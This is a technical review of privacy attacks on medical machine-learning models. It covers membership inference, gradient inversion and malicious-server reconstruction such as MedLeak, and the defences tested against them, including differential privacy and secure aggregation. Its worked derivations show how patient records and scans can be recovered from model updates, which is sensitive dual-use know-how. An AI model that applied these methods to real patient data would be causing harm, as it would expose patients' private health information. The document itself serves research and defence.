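For each collection they trained 200 networks, each on a random half of the patients, so about 100 networks had trained on any given record. They calculated an AUC for each record from the networks' confidence on it, using the same bell-curve method as in the insurer example. A patient's score is the highest AUC among that patient's records, because an attacker who confirms that one record was in the training data has confirmed that the patient was too.

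The researchers needed to keep each patient's records together, either all in a model's training data or all out of it. In early trials they divided up single records instead, which understated the attack's success against patients with several similar scans. EMBED has 18 or 19 mammograms per woman on average, so a model trained on all but one of a woman's scans has still learned from her data.

The researchers took precautions against overfitting, such as keeping only the version of each model that did best on new data, and the models' diagnostic performance was within a few percentage points of published results. But the models were small, with about 1.5 million weights each, and most of the images were only 64 pixels across.

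Every collection had a small group of highly vulnerable patients, some with AUCs close to 1. Yet when the researchers ran LiRA in the usual way and pooled all the records, the AUC was close to 0.5. Chance can't explain the AUCs near 1, because if a record's true AUC is 0.5, an estimate from 100 models trained with it and 100 trained without it has a standard error of about 0.04. By chance alone, the highest estimate among EMBED's 360,000 mammograms would then be only about 0.7.

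Pooled results can hide these patients even if researchers report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. If an attacker can identify one patient in 10,000 with certainty and has to guess about the rest, that one patient raises the true-positive rate by only 0.01 percentage points, which is easy to miss. Knolle and colleagues therefore want audits to report results for each patient, or for each record if the data don't show which records belong to the same person.

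Their scores apply only if the attacker has good reference models trained on similar patients. The attacker must also hold the patient's most revealing record, because that record determines the score.

But the attacker may not need the whole record. Knolle and colleagues tested this on the two datasets without images by setting the values the attacker lacked to zero. In one test on the emergency records, the attacker had only 20 of the 64 items, such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, which an employer or relative might know. In a test on the electrocardiograms, the attacker had one of the 12 leads. The attacks were generally less successful, but their AUCs were still high for some patients.

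### Larger models and unusual patients

More powerful models put many more patients at risk. For the skin images, Knolle and colleagues counted the patients for whom the attack had an AUC of at least 0.95. They treated each image as a different patient because the collection has no patient identifiers.

| Model | Image width | Share with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small residual network | 64 pixels | None |
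| Larger residual network | 64 pixels | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 pixels | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same vision transformer | 128 pixels | 1 in 10 |

Residual networks and vision transformers are two common designs for image models. Knolle and colleagues attribute the increase to model capacity, but the largest jump in the table, a hundredfold one, is between two versions of the same transformer. The second version uses more detailed images, which presumably give the model more to memorise about each patient. The researchers also trained all the models with settings they chose for the smallest one, so a hospital that tuned a large model carefully might see somewhat different numbers.

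On the skin images, the more exposed models were also much better at diagnosis, so the risk is hard to avoid. On CheXpert, the larger models again put more patients at risk, though fewer than on the skin images. But the transformers were worse at diagnosis there than the residual networks, so a hospital would have had no reason to accept the extra risk.

Knolle and colleagues link these results to a theory of why good models memorise. Medical data contain many rare kinds of case, each with only a few examples. A model will fail on the next such patient unless it learns from those few individual records. If the theory is right, some conflict between accuracy and privacy is unavoidable for rare diseases.

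Knolle and colleagues compared the 1% of records that had the highest membership inference AUCs to the whole collection. Groups under-represented in the training data often made up a disproportionately large share of these most vulnerable records. The biggest difference was for mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer, almost 13% of which were in the most vulnerable 1%. The models were trained only to predict breast density and received no information about tumours.

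In the emergency records, patients on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes) appeared among the most vulnerable 1% of records 2.3 times as often as expected, although more than 97% of Medicaid records were outside that group. Black patients were overrepresented by 31% and patients with cancer by 18%. Group size seems to explain only part of these differences, because its correlation with vulnerability was weak to moderate.

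### Two public chest X-ray models

Knolle and colleagues also attacked two chest X-ray models that anyone can download from the software library TorchXRayVision. One was trained on CheXpert, from Stanford, and the other on MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston. They used RMIA with a single reference model from the same library, trained on a third collection of X-rays. They therefore didn't need to train any models and could run the whole attack on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

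The test used 25,000 X-rays from each hospital. For each model, X-rays from its own hospital counted as members and those from the other hospital as non-members. The AUC was 0.61 for the Stanford model and 0.65 for the Boston model.

These figures show that the attack needs few resources, but they probably reflect both membership and the source of the X-rays. A model trained at Stanford may be more confident on any Stanford X-ray, including those of patients who were never in its training data, because it was trained on images from Stanford's scanners and patients. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups differ and say the result isn't comparable with standard tests, though they expect a real attacker to face the same kind of difference. That expectation is reasonable, but the attack could still wrongly flag a Stanford patient who was not in the training data. A test with Stanford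 X-rays held back from training would show how much of the 0.61 is due to membership.

### Why federated training doesn't protect a finished model

Knolle and colleagues did not use federated learning, but the averaging formula shows why the same attacks would work on a federated model. Suppose that in each round every hospital takes one step using all its records. The server then combines the hospitals' gradients in proportion to their numbers of records:

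$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \nabla \ell_k(w) = \nabla \ell(w)$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the average loss on hospital $k$'s records and $\ell$ is the average loss on all hospitals' records. The right-hand side is the gradient the server would have computed if it held all the records. So the final model is the same as one trained on pooled data, and it has memorised the same patients to the same degree. An insurer who submits an X-ray gets the same prediction from it as from the pooled model.

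Hospitals normally take many training steps between rounds, so the final model will usually differ somewhat from a centrally trained one. But the procedure does not limit how closely the model can fit one patient's record.

Federation might reduce the risk indirectly, because it trains the model on more patients than any single hospital has, and a model trained on more patients usually overfits less. This would help typical patients most, but attacks reach near-perfect AUCs mostly on atypical patients.

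### The NIST genomics exercise

A federation also gives attackers the models that individual clients send to the server, which Knolle and colleagues left out. NIST's 2025 exercise focused on these models and tested whether clients could protect genetic data from an untrusted central server by adding noise, using differential privacy.

The organisers used soybean data first because, according to NIST's *PETs Testbeds*, plant data pose no privacy risk to individuals. NIST had announced cancer data for the second phase but used dog genomes instead, as a closer substitute for human ones. Each species had a membership task and a reconstruction task. Each team could submit up to three attempts before every leaderboard update, and NIST scored them by the percentage of correct answers and counted the best one.

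In the soybean membership task, four clients had each trained a network to predict seed coat colour. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes the task from an entrant's point of view. Entrants received 73 complete records and had to say which of the four clients, if any, had trained on each one. They could submit records to each client's model and see its predictions. They also had some records that no client had used and others that a client might have used, and they knew exactly which plants belonged to Client 4, as if that client were colluding with the server. Each client's model came in three versions, one with no differential privacy, one with epsilon set to 200 (very weak protection) and one with epsilon set to 10.

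The conditions favoured an attacker. Each record had 125,767 columns of genetic data, but each client held only about 50 to 200 records, according to NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026). A network with so many inputs and so few examples can easily memorise the examples, particularly when it makes 100 passes through them, as these did. Bertoli points out that clients in real federations usually make far fewer passes in each round.

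NIST chose data with few records and many columns because it resembles medical genetics, where a hospital may have 50 or 100 patients with a condition and millions of columns for each. But its team has not found anyone who has used federated learning on genetic data to make a discovery that changed medical practice, so the exercise is more a test of what hospitals may want to do than of what they already do.

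### How good were the attacks?

In June 2025, while the exercise was still running, *Developing Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that most teams were re-identifying 20% to 30% of the records, even with differential privacy. That is about what guessing would achieve. Once an attacker knows which plants belong to Client 4, four possible answers remain for each of the others, and Bertoli puts the score for random answers at about 26%. Most of the teams Mitchell describes had therefore found little or nothing.

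Other measures also need to be compared with guessing. *Securing Genomic Data Against Inference Attacks in Federated Learning Environments* (Pathade and Patil, 2025) simulated a federation of five clients with 20,000 artificial genetic records. Its gradient-based attack found 97% of the members, and 79% of the records it flagged were members. But 80% of all the records were members, so an attacker who flagged every record without looking at the model would find 100% of the members and be right 80% of the time, which is slightly better on both measures.

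A few entrants in the NIST exercise did much better than guessing. Bertoli's attack had the highest score on the soybean models without differential privacy, at 53%. It used seven simple classifiers, each trained to distinguish records a client might have used from records no client had used. A final classifier combined their outputs with the client model's loss, after learning how much weight to give each from Client 4, where the right answers were known.

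Client 4 had just 13 members among the 116 records that Bertoli could check, so the final classifier had few examples to learn from. Its accuracy on Client 4 was 91%, but calling every record a non-member would have scored 89%. The 53% on the 73 unseen records is much better evidence that the attack worked.

In NIST's own results, presented in June 2026, the most successful attack on the most vulnerable client's model did better and was right 80% of the time. Building a good attack may not take much expertise. One entrant, "m00c0w", used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, to create an attack that NIST calls highly successful.

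### Recovering genes

The reconstruction tasks were harder. Entrants received a gradient from a client's training and tried to work out the genetic data behind it. Most of any genome is the same in nearly every individual, so an attacker can get most of it right by copying the public reference genome. NIST therefore looked for genes that would identify an individual. It kept the columns that vary most across the population, grouped those that tend to vary together, and picked genes from the most variable and independent groups. About 30 of these genes were enough to single out more than 80% of the individuals in the data.

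On the soybean task, entrants recovered less than 10% of the identifying genes, with or without differential privacy. The clients' models represented each genetic letter as four columns, with a 1 in the column for the right letter and a 0 in the other three. An attacker who answered 0 everywhere would therefore get about 75% of the columns right without recovering any genes. When NIST gave credit for correct zeros, the entrants' accuracy was much higher, close to the percentage of zeros.

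On the dog task, NIST gave the problem separately to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation and project partner. Both used the fact that exactly one of the four columns must be 1 and reduced the number of columns they had to solve for. Their accuracy on the identifying genes reached 40%, a large improvement that came from handling the data format better. The low scores on the soybean task may therefore reflect the limits of the attacks more than the amount of information in the gradients.

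The seriousness of 40% accuracy depends on how accurate guessing would be. If all four DNA letters were equally common at a position, a guess would be right 25% of the time. Choosing the most common letter would do better wherever one letter dominates. A recovered set of genes with 60% errors would also be hard to match confidently to a person, though it might narrow down the candidates.

In another test, which NIST calls the "Hound Hunt", the attacker had to tell whether a gradient came from data that included a hound. This is a group property, like the ones that Melis and colleagues inferred from photographs. The attacks were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

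### Did differential privacy make a difference?

Bertoli and NIST disagree about how the privacy setting affected the attack, although they appear to describe the same soybean models. In Bertoli's results, the attack became steadily less successful as the setting became stricter.

| Privacy setting | Bertoli's attack | Best other entry in Bertoli's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% (39 of 73) | 30% (22 of 73) |
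| Epsilon 200 | 38% (28 of 73) | 29% (21 of 73) |
| Epsilon 10 | 25% (18 of 73) | 27% (20 of 73) |

At epsilon 10, no entry in the list did noticeably better than guessing. However, NIST reports that all three settings limited the most successful membership attacks to a similar degree, even though they affected the models' performance very differently. While preparing the exercise, its team also found that membership attacks still worked with far more noise than it took to make a model useless.

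The small number of records explains only part of the disagreement. With 73 records, each of Bertoli's percentages has a margin of error of 10 or 11 points, so either the fall from 53% to 38% or the fall from 38% to 25% could be due to chance. But the overall fall from 53% to 25%, or from 39 correct answers to 18, would be very unlikely if the attack worked equally well at all three settings.

The most likely explanation is that NIST and Bertoli measured success differently. NIST's 80% is for the most vulnerable client, while Bertoli's percentages are for all the records together. Suppose 10 of the 73 records belonged to an especially vulnerable client, and an attack got 8 of them right at every noise setting. If the number it got right among the other 63 fell from 31 to 10 as the noise increased, the total would drop from 39 to 18, as Bertoli found, while the vulnerable client remained at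 80%. With only 10 records, though, that 80% would be very uncertain. The two figures may also have different baselines. If NIST counted yes-or-no answers about a single client, guessing could score 50% or more.

Bertoli also followed one attack across the three settings, whereas NIST reported the most successful attacks, which may have differed between settings. The failure of one attack at epsilon 10 doesn't prove that the model has stopped leaking. Bertoli's final classifier was trained on one client's 13 members and then applied to three other clients, which could easily fail once noise had blurred the models' predictions. Even so, the total scores that Bertoli lists show no sign of a much better attack at epsilon 10.

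In Bertoli's table, the models with differential privacy also used a different training method and a different kind of internal normalisation from the models without it. Some of the first fall, from 53% to 38%, may be due to these changes and not to the noise. The two versions with differential privacy had the same design, so they are easier to compare, but the fall between them, from 38% to 25%, is too small to rule out chance.

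Bertoli also measured how many of Client 4's members an attack could find while wrongly flagging at most 1 of 103 non-members. The table compares the combined attack with a simplified form of LiRA, which used known non-member records instead of reference models.

| Privacy setting | Combined attack | Simplified LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Epsilon 200 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
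| Epsilon 10 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

Without differential privacy, the simplified LiRA did better than the combined attack and found nearly every member. At epsilon 200 it found none, while the combined attack still found four. A federation that had tested only the simplified LiRA would have wrongly concluded that epsilon 200 was safe. The zeros at epsilon 10 also call for some caution, because another attack might find members that these missed, and because finding none of 13 members is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 20%.

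At epsilon 10, differential privacy allows one record to make a result up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely. This limit is so loose that both Bertoli's result, which was close to guessing, and NIST's 80% figure are consistent with it.

On the evidence so far, differential privacy made a good attack less effective on the average record, but a hospital couldn't rely on epsilon 10 to protect the most exposed client. In both sources, the stricter setting also made the model less accurate. In Bertoli's own simulation of the full federation, the shared model predicted seed colour correctly about 93% of the time without noise and 80% to 85% of the time at epsilon 200. At epsilon 10 it never learned the task properly, and its final accuracy was between 16% and 47%.

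Knolle and colleagues had clearer results with far more records. On the electrocardiograms and mammograms, stricter privacy settings lowered the attack's success against patients, and in most tests the attack's AUC stayed within the limit implied by the privacy guarantee for every patient. At epsilon 1, it exceeded the limit for some patients because the guarantee covered single records and many patients had contributed several. A guarantee covering all of a patient's records would fix this.

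### An attack on four hospitals' updates

Raggio and colleagues tested an attack by a server that sees each centre's updates. Their federation trains a network to turn brain MRI scans into artificial CT scans for radiotherapy planning, which could spare patients the radiation of a real CT scan. The four centres had 15, 14, 21 and 29 patients and used about 70% of them for training. All four sent an update in each of the 20 rounds.

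The attack, FedMIA, compares the direction of each hospital's update with the gradient of the target record. The server had the patient's original MRI and CT scans and tested small batches of images from them. It used the updates from the last round to distinguish members from non-members, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99 depending on the centre. Zhu and colleagues tried FedMIA on skin images and, with one of their two networks, got AUCs of only 0.62 and 0.64.

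The small number of patients is probably one reason for the difference. When a hospital trains on 10 to 20 patients, each one has a large effect on its update. Another reason may be that the centres' MRI machines had different magnet strengths and settings, and their scans varied in resolution. If the non-members were other centres' patients, the attack could do well just by telling the scanners apart. Zhu and colleagues warned about a similar problem when clients hold very different data. A better test would draw the non-members from the same hospital and scanner as the members.

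There were also too few patients to measure success at a very low false-positive rate, since one false positive among 20 non-members is a rate of 5%. The AUCs show that the updates contained a strong signal, but they don't show whether a server could pick out one member among thousands of possible patients.

Raggio and colleagues then repeated the attack with secure aggregation. The AUC fell to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54 at the four centres, with almost no effect on the quality of the artificial scans. The researchers describe all four values as near random, but 0.23 is far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. An attacker who reversed every answer at that centre would have an AUC of 0.77. The centre had only 15 patients, so the low value may well be due to chance. It would still be worth repeating the test with more patients before treating that centre as safe.

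## How can a model update reveal a scan or a medical record?

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to work out a patient's record from the hospital's update. Unlike membership inference, this doesn't require a copy of the record. It can succeed because the hospital calculates its update from the records, and for a very simple model, anyone with the update can run that calculation backwards.

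### An exact leak from a simple model

Suppose a clinic trains a model to predict whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month. It uses only the patient's age and creatinine, a blood measurement that rises when the kidneys work poorly. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, plus one more adjustable number called the bias:

$$z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$$

This is a linear layer. The model then converts $z$ into a probability, $p$. With the usual loss, the rate at which the loss changes with $z$ is just the error, $\delta = p - y$, where $y$ is 1 if the patient came back and 0 if not. The chain rule then gives the gradient:

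$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_k} = \delta\, x_k \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \delta$$

The weight gradient is the error times the input, and the bias gradient is the error alone. Their quotient is therefore the input:

$$x_k = \frac{\partial \ell / \partial w_k}{\partial \ell / \partial b}$$

If a model gives a 60-year-old patient with a creatinine of 1.4 a 50% chance of coming back, and the patient does not, the error is 0.5. The clinic's gradient is then 30 for the age weight, 0.7 for the creatinine weight and 0.5 for the bias. The server divides the first two by the bias gradient and gets 60 and 1.4, which is the whole record. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Recover User’s Private Training Image Data by Gradient in Federated Learning*, trace this result to work by Phong and colleagues in 2017.

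Gong and colleagues write that leaving out the bias disables the attack, but it only prevents the division. The weight gradients are still 30 and 0.7, in the same proportion as the patient's values. If the inputs were the pixels of an X-ray, the weight gradients would form the same picture with a different overall brightness.

A second patient causes more trouble. Suppose this patient is 40, has a creatinine of 0.8 and an error of 0.25, which adds 10, 0.2 and 0.25 to the gradient. The server sees only the totals:

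$$\frac{30 + 10}{0.5 + 0.25} = 53.3 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.7 + 0.2}{0.5 + 0.25} = 1.2$$

The result is an average of the two patients, weighted toward the one with the larger error. It can also fall outside the range of their values. For example, if the second patient had come back after the model gave a 75% chance of it, the error would be −0.25 and the quotients would be 80 and 2.0.

A 53-year-old with a creatinine of 1.2 is a plausible patient, so an attacker controlling the server may not realise that the recovered record is a mixture. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, point out that attackers can check whether a reconstructed image or sentence makes sense, which is much harder with a row of numbers. They think this has created a false impression that tabular data is less vulnerable, and they propose an attack whose reconstructions the attacker can verify.

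### Searching for a matching image

A network for X-rays usually starts with convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The gradient adds up the contributions from all the positions, so simple division no longer works. Gradient inversion searches for the image instead:

1. The attacker starts with an image of random noise and a guess at its label.
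2. The attacker runs this image through the model that the client received, and computes the gradient it would have produced.
3. The attacker measures how far this gradient is from the client's real one.
4. The attacker adjusts the pixels to reduce the difference, and goes back to step 2, often thousands of times.

If $g$ is the client's gradient, the attacker is looking for

$$(\hat{x}, \hat{y}) = \arg\min_{x,\,y} \left\| \nabla \ell(x, y) - g \right\|^2$$

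Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han introduced this attack in 2019 as Deep Leakage from Gradients. They searched for the image and the label together and recovered images almost pixel for pixel on small networks.

Geiping and colleagues changed the measure of distance in 2020. They matched only the direction of the two gradients, using the same cosine similarity as FedMIA, and added a term that favours smooth images:

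$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla \ell(x, y),\, g \rangle}{\|\nabla \ell(x, y)\|\,\|g\|} + \alpha\, \text{TV}(x)$$

TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is large for random noise and small for most photographs and scans, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The length of a gradient depends heavily on how wrong the model still is, so its direction is a better guide to what is in the image. With this version, Geiping and colleagues could attack larger images and deeper networks.

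The method has changed little since then. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attribute most later gains to easier conditions or extra information for the attacker, such as a generator trained on similar images.

### What gets in the way

**Batch size.** The readmission model's gradient has three numbers, but two patients have four unknown values between them, so many different pairs of patients would produce the same gradient. A similar ambiguity appears in practice with image networks, even though their gradients have millions of entries. Valadi and colleagues attacked Swin-T, a vision transformer, and recovered some recognisable structure from the gradient of a single photograph (SSIM 0.39), but the result for a batch of two was almost pure noise (SSIM 0.11).

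**Several local steps.** A hospital that takes $T$ training steps before replying sends back weights that differ from the original ones by

$$w_0 - w_T = \eta\,(g_0 + g_1 + \dots + g_{T-1})$$

When a hospital trains for several steps before sending an update, the update combines gradients from different batches and slightly different weights. If the weights changed very little, the server can treat the update as a single gradient from one large batch. Otherwise, its search for the patient data has to include the hospital's whole training procedure. The extra steps make reconstruction harder but not impossible, since Dimitrov and colleagues published an attack in 2022 on updates from several passes through the data.

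Not knowing the labels is usually the easiest obstacle for an attacker to overcome. In a model with several classes, the error for each class is its predicted probability, minus 1 if that class is correct. Suppose the model gives an X-ray a 20% chance of pneumonia, 70% of being normal and 10% of showing something else. If the patient has pneumonia, the errors are −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. Only the correct class has a negative error, and the server can read the signs from the gradient of the last layer. Zhao and colleagues described this method, as Gong and colleagues explain, and Yin and colleagues extended it to batches in which no label occurs twice. Repeated labels are a problem for the attacker, and they are unavoidable if a hospital trains on batches of ten X-rays with only two possible labels.

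Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs so that each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the current batch. Each image therefore affects how the others are rescaled, and each change to the attacker's guess also changes the rescaling. After training, the layers use stored averages instead. Some hospitals "freeze" these layers so that the layers use the stored averages during training as well.

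Valadi and colleagues could not reconstruct images from a standard ResNet-18 that trained normally, but they could when freezing made it use stored averages. A version of the network with a small design change, normalising values before each convolution instead of after it, leaked images even in normal training.

Batch normalisation also creates a leak of its own, because clients often send their stored averages back with the update. By default, the new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the current batch's mean, so the server can work out that mean exactly after one training step:

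$$\mu_{\text{batch}} = 10\,\mu_{\text{new}} - 9\,\mu_{\text{old}}$$

If the server sent out an average of 2.0 and gets back 2.1, the batch mean was 3.0. Valadi and colleagues used these means to rule out images that didn't fit. This raised the SSIM of their reconstructions from 0.030 to 0.054 on batches of 16 small photographs. Both values are very low, and the researchers relied partly on looking at the images to decide that the attack had worked.

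### Tests on X-rays, skin images and brain scans

*Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Ziegler, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2022) simulated 36 hospitals training a model to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. Five hospitals had large collections of adult X-rays from CheXpert. The other 31 had between one and a few hundred images each, of either adults or children. The researchers tested ResNet50 and DenseNet121 with images 224 pixels across. An honest-but-curious server that already knew the labels ran Geiping and colleagues' attack three times per target, for 20,000 steps each time.

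The targets were hospitals with at most ten training images. Each trained once on all its images in a single batch, so its update was one gradient and the server didn't have to account for several local steps.

The attack worked only when the hospital froze the batch-normalisation layers. When the hospital trained the whole network, the attack recovered nothing useful from the first round. Ziegler and colleagues tried freezing these layers because batch normalisation makes it hard to calculate a differential privacy guarantee. But a hospital that freezes them without also adding the noise that differential privacy requires may be more vulnerable to the attack than one that trains the whole network.

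The table shows the average PSNR after four rounds of training, with frozen layers.

| Images in the batch | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4 dB | 11.7 dB |
| 2 | 11.8 dB | 12.5 dB |
| 4 | 14.6 dB | 12.7 dB |
| 10 | 9.0 dB | 8.2 dB |

Even the best of these averages, 18.4 decibels, corresponds to a typical error of about 31 grey levels out of 255, and 9 decibels corresponds to about 90. Yet Ziegler and colleagues report that at least one image in each batch was recognisable, including in the batches of ten. The failed attack on the fully trained ResNet50 scored 9.7 decibels, higher than the average for the batch of ten. Average PSNR is therefore a poor guide to whether one patient in a batch has lost their privacy.

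The scores also call for some caution. The server recovers the images in no particular order, so the researchers paired each reconstruction with the original it resembled most, which tends to raise the scores. They did not report how well the reconstructions matched other patients' X-rays.

The researchers tested whether the reconstructions revealed anything about the patients by training separate models to predict sex and age from X-rays, then applying them to 35 reconstructed images. The AUC for sex was 0.69 on images recovered from ResNet50, almost as good as the 0.71 on the originals, and 0.56 on those from DenseNet121. Age predictions were off by about 15 years for both networks, compared with 11.5 years on the originals and about 19 years on reconstructions that showed nothing. This suggests that some personal information survived. But with only 35 images, an AUC has a margin of error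 of almost 0.2, so the difference between the two networks could easily be due to chance.

Ziegler and colleagues were surprised that the attack worked better later in training, whereas earlier research had found trained models harder to attack. With ResNet50, PSNR rose from 12.3 decibels in the first round to 18.4 after four rounds, but this was for a single image and results varied a lot between attempts. *Privacy Risks Analysis and Mitigation in Federated Learning for Medical Images* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2023) found something similar with skin images. Its attack recovered 82% of images from a network already trained on ordinary photographs and 62% from an untrained one.

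Das and colleagues also attacked small networks with a method close to Deep Leakage from Gradients. They counted a reconstruction as successful if its SSIM was at least 0.9, and recovered 49% of skin images, 55% of chest X-rays and 76% of brain MRI scans. The average SSIM for the skin images was only 0.50, so the failed reconstructions must have been almost entirely unlike the originals. These results are much better than Ziegler and colleagues', but the images were only 32 pixels across and had about one-fiftieth as many pixels to recover. At that size, the originals would already have lost many details that matter to a doctor or might identify a patient.

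Larger scans have been harder to recover. Raggio and colleagues also tried gradient inversion on their MRI-to-CT network, attempting to reconstruct a single MRI slice, 256 pixels across, from the gradient of that slice alone. After 30,000 steps, the reconstruction had an SSIM of 0.16 and a PSNR of 11 decibels. A rough head shape appeared within the first 5,000 steps, and the image stopped improving after 15,000.

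Even the head shape may not have come from the gradient, because the attack searched only the area of the slice that the patient's anatomy filled, and that area already shows the outline. Raggio and colleagues attribute the failure partly to batch normalisation and partly to federated training, in which a gradient covers several patients. The second reason can't explain their result, because they attacked one slice at a time. They also used the 2019 method, so a newer attack might recover more.

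FedMIA had still worked well against this federation, so a hospital shouldn't treat a failed reconstruction as evidence that its updates are safe.

### A server that changes the model

Everything above assumes the server sends out an ordinary model. A malicious server can add a layer designed to keep records separate, so that the exact division from the readmission example works on a whole batch.

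Each of the many neurons in the added layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and adds its own bias. The neuron outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. When it outputs zero for a record, that record adds nothing to the neuron's gradient. The server can therefore choose the biases so that different neurons respond to different groups of patients.

Suppose the server gives the readmission model one neuron that responds only to patients over 30 and another that responds only to patients over 50. It also connects both neurons to the rest of the model in the same way, so that each patient has the same error at both. The 60-year-old and the 40-year-old then produce these gradients:

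| | Age weight | Creatinine weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron for over-30s (both patients) | 40 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Neuron for over-50s (the 60-year-old) | 30 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Difference (the 40-year-old) | 10 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Dividing the second row by its bias entry gives 60 and 1.4, and dividing the third row by its bias entry gives 40 and 0.8. The server has now recovered both patients' values exactly, where previously the gradient gave only a mixture of them.

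The server can sort images by average brightness, using hundreds or thousands of thresholds. It subtracts the gradients of neighbouring neurons, which leaves only the images whose brightness lies between two thresholds. The server recovers an image exactly if it is the only one in that range, but gets a blend if there are several. Fowl and colleagues published this kind of attack in 2021.

### MedLeak and radiology reports

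*MedLeak* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in 2025) adapted the attack to medical data and found a way around secure aggregation. The server sends the altered layer to the hospital it wants to attack, and sends the other hospitals a version whose thresholds are so high that no image activates it. The other hospitals then contribute zeros to that part of the update, so the sum for that part is the target's own gradient, even though the cryptography works as intended.

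The experiment simulated five hospitals, each training for five local steps. The server chose the brightness thresholds using other images from the same collection. The table shows the share of the target's images that the server recovered. An image counted as recovered if its reconstruction had a PSNR above 20 decibels and an SSIM above 0.9.

| Images | Width | 100 images at once | 500 images at once |
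|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (ChestMNIST) | 28 pixels | 100% | 96% |
| Chest X-rays (COVIDx CXR-4) | 224 pixels | 95% | 81% |
| Brain MRI scans | 224 pixels | 96% | 80% |

The average PSNR was at least 87 decibels in every test, which means an error of about a hundredth of a grey level, so the successful reconstructions were practically copies. Recovering 500 images took less than ten seconds. Increasing the number of hospitals to as many as 25 made no difference, and longer local training had very little effect.

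Shi and colleagues write that the server recovers every image perfectly if it has at least as many brightness ranges as there are images. This is too optimistic, because two images can fall into the same range even when others are empty. If $m$ images fall at random into $k$ equally likely ranges, the chance that a particular image is alone is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{m-1}$$

With 100 images and 250 ranges, the formula gives only 67%. The recovery rates for the larger chest X-rays are roughly what it gives for 2,000 to 2,500 ranges. A server can add more neurons, but this makes the extra layer larger and easier to notice. The server also needs a good estimate of how bright the hospital's images are. Shi and colleagues took their reference images from the same source as the targets, so a hospital with a different scanner might be harder to attack.

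Recovering text takes one more step because a language model first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. The server places its layer just after this conversion, recovers the numbers and looks up the word or piece that matches them most closely. Shi and colleagues recovered 94% of texts when the target trained on 20 texts of up to 200 words, and about 76% when it trained on 100. Fewer than 1% of the words were wrong in the texts they counted as recovered. The texts were abstracts of medical research papers, not notes about individual patients.

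In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues (2026) used real clinical text with the patients' identities removed. Six simulated hospitals trained a small language model on radiology reports, diagnostic reports and discharge summaries. The server had altered the model and could see each hospital's update separately, with no defences in place. The researchers divided the documents into passages of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and counted how many the server recovered exactly.

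The server recovered 65% to 75% of passages in batches of 64, across the documents and methods of splitting words tested. On the discharge summaries, it recovered only 27% to 29% of passages in batches of 256. The method of splitting words made no significant difference. A typical report fills 5 to 40 passages, so the share of complete reports recovered may be different.

The larger batches failed because of averaging, which had also merged the two patients into one 53-year-old. The altered layer had 1,000 ranges, but 256 passages contain 8,192 tokens. When different words fall into the same range, the server recovers their average, and the nearest word to an average is usually a common one, so rare clinical terms tend to disappear first. The high success rate with 64 passages is surprising, since even they contain 2,048 tokens. Repeated words may help explain it, because the average of several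 copies of a word is still that word. The server also used the language model to choose between close candidates.

### Are these attacks realistic?

The main objection to gradient inversion is that researchers have often given the attacker information or conditions that a real attacker wouldn't have. Huang and colleagues argued in 2021 that leading attacks assumed knowledge of the private labels and the private batch's normalisation statistics, and were much weaker without that knowledge. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found in 2023 that existing attacks were impractical against hospitals that update these statistics during training, but they also designed an attack that worked on medical images in that setting.

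Valadi and colleagues respond that this newer attack relies heavily on knowing the general structure of medical images and wouldn't easily transfer to ordinary photographs. That limitation does little to protect hospitals, because any attacker can find out what a chest X-ray looks like. But the attack's reliance on prior knowledge does make it harder to tell which parts of a reconstruction came from the patient and which came from what the attacker already knew about such images.

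Recent reviews mostly side with the sceptics. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the attacks pose "limited threats" to practical systems. Valadi and colleagues read two other 2025 reviews as supporting this view: *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues) and *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues). However, *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the same conference as Du and colleagues' review, describes work on reconstructing data in realistic settings.

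Valadi and colleagues' own tests are useful because they favoured the attacker. The server knew the labels, and each client's update came from one image and one training step. The researchers attacked five modern image networks at full resolution and recovered recognisable structure only from Swin-T. They also attacked three networks that locate objects in photographs, and recovered nothing in normal training.

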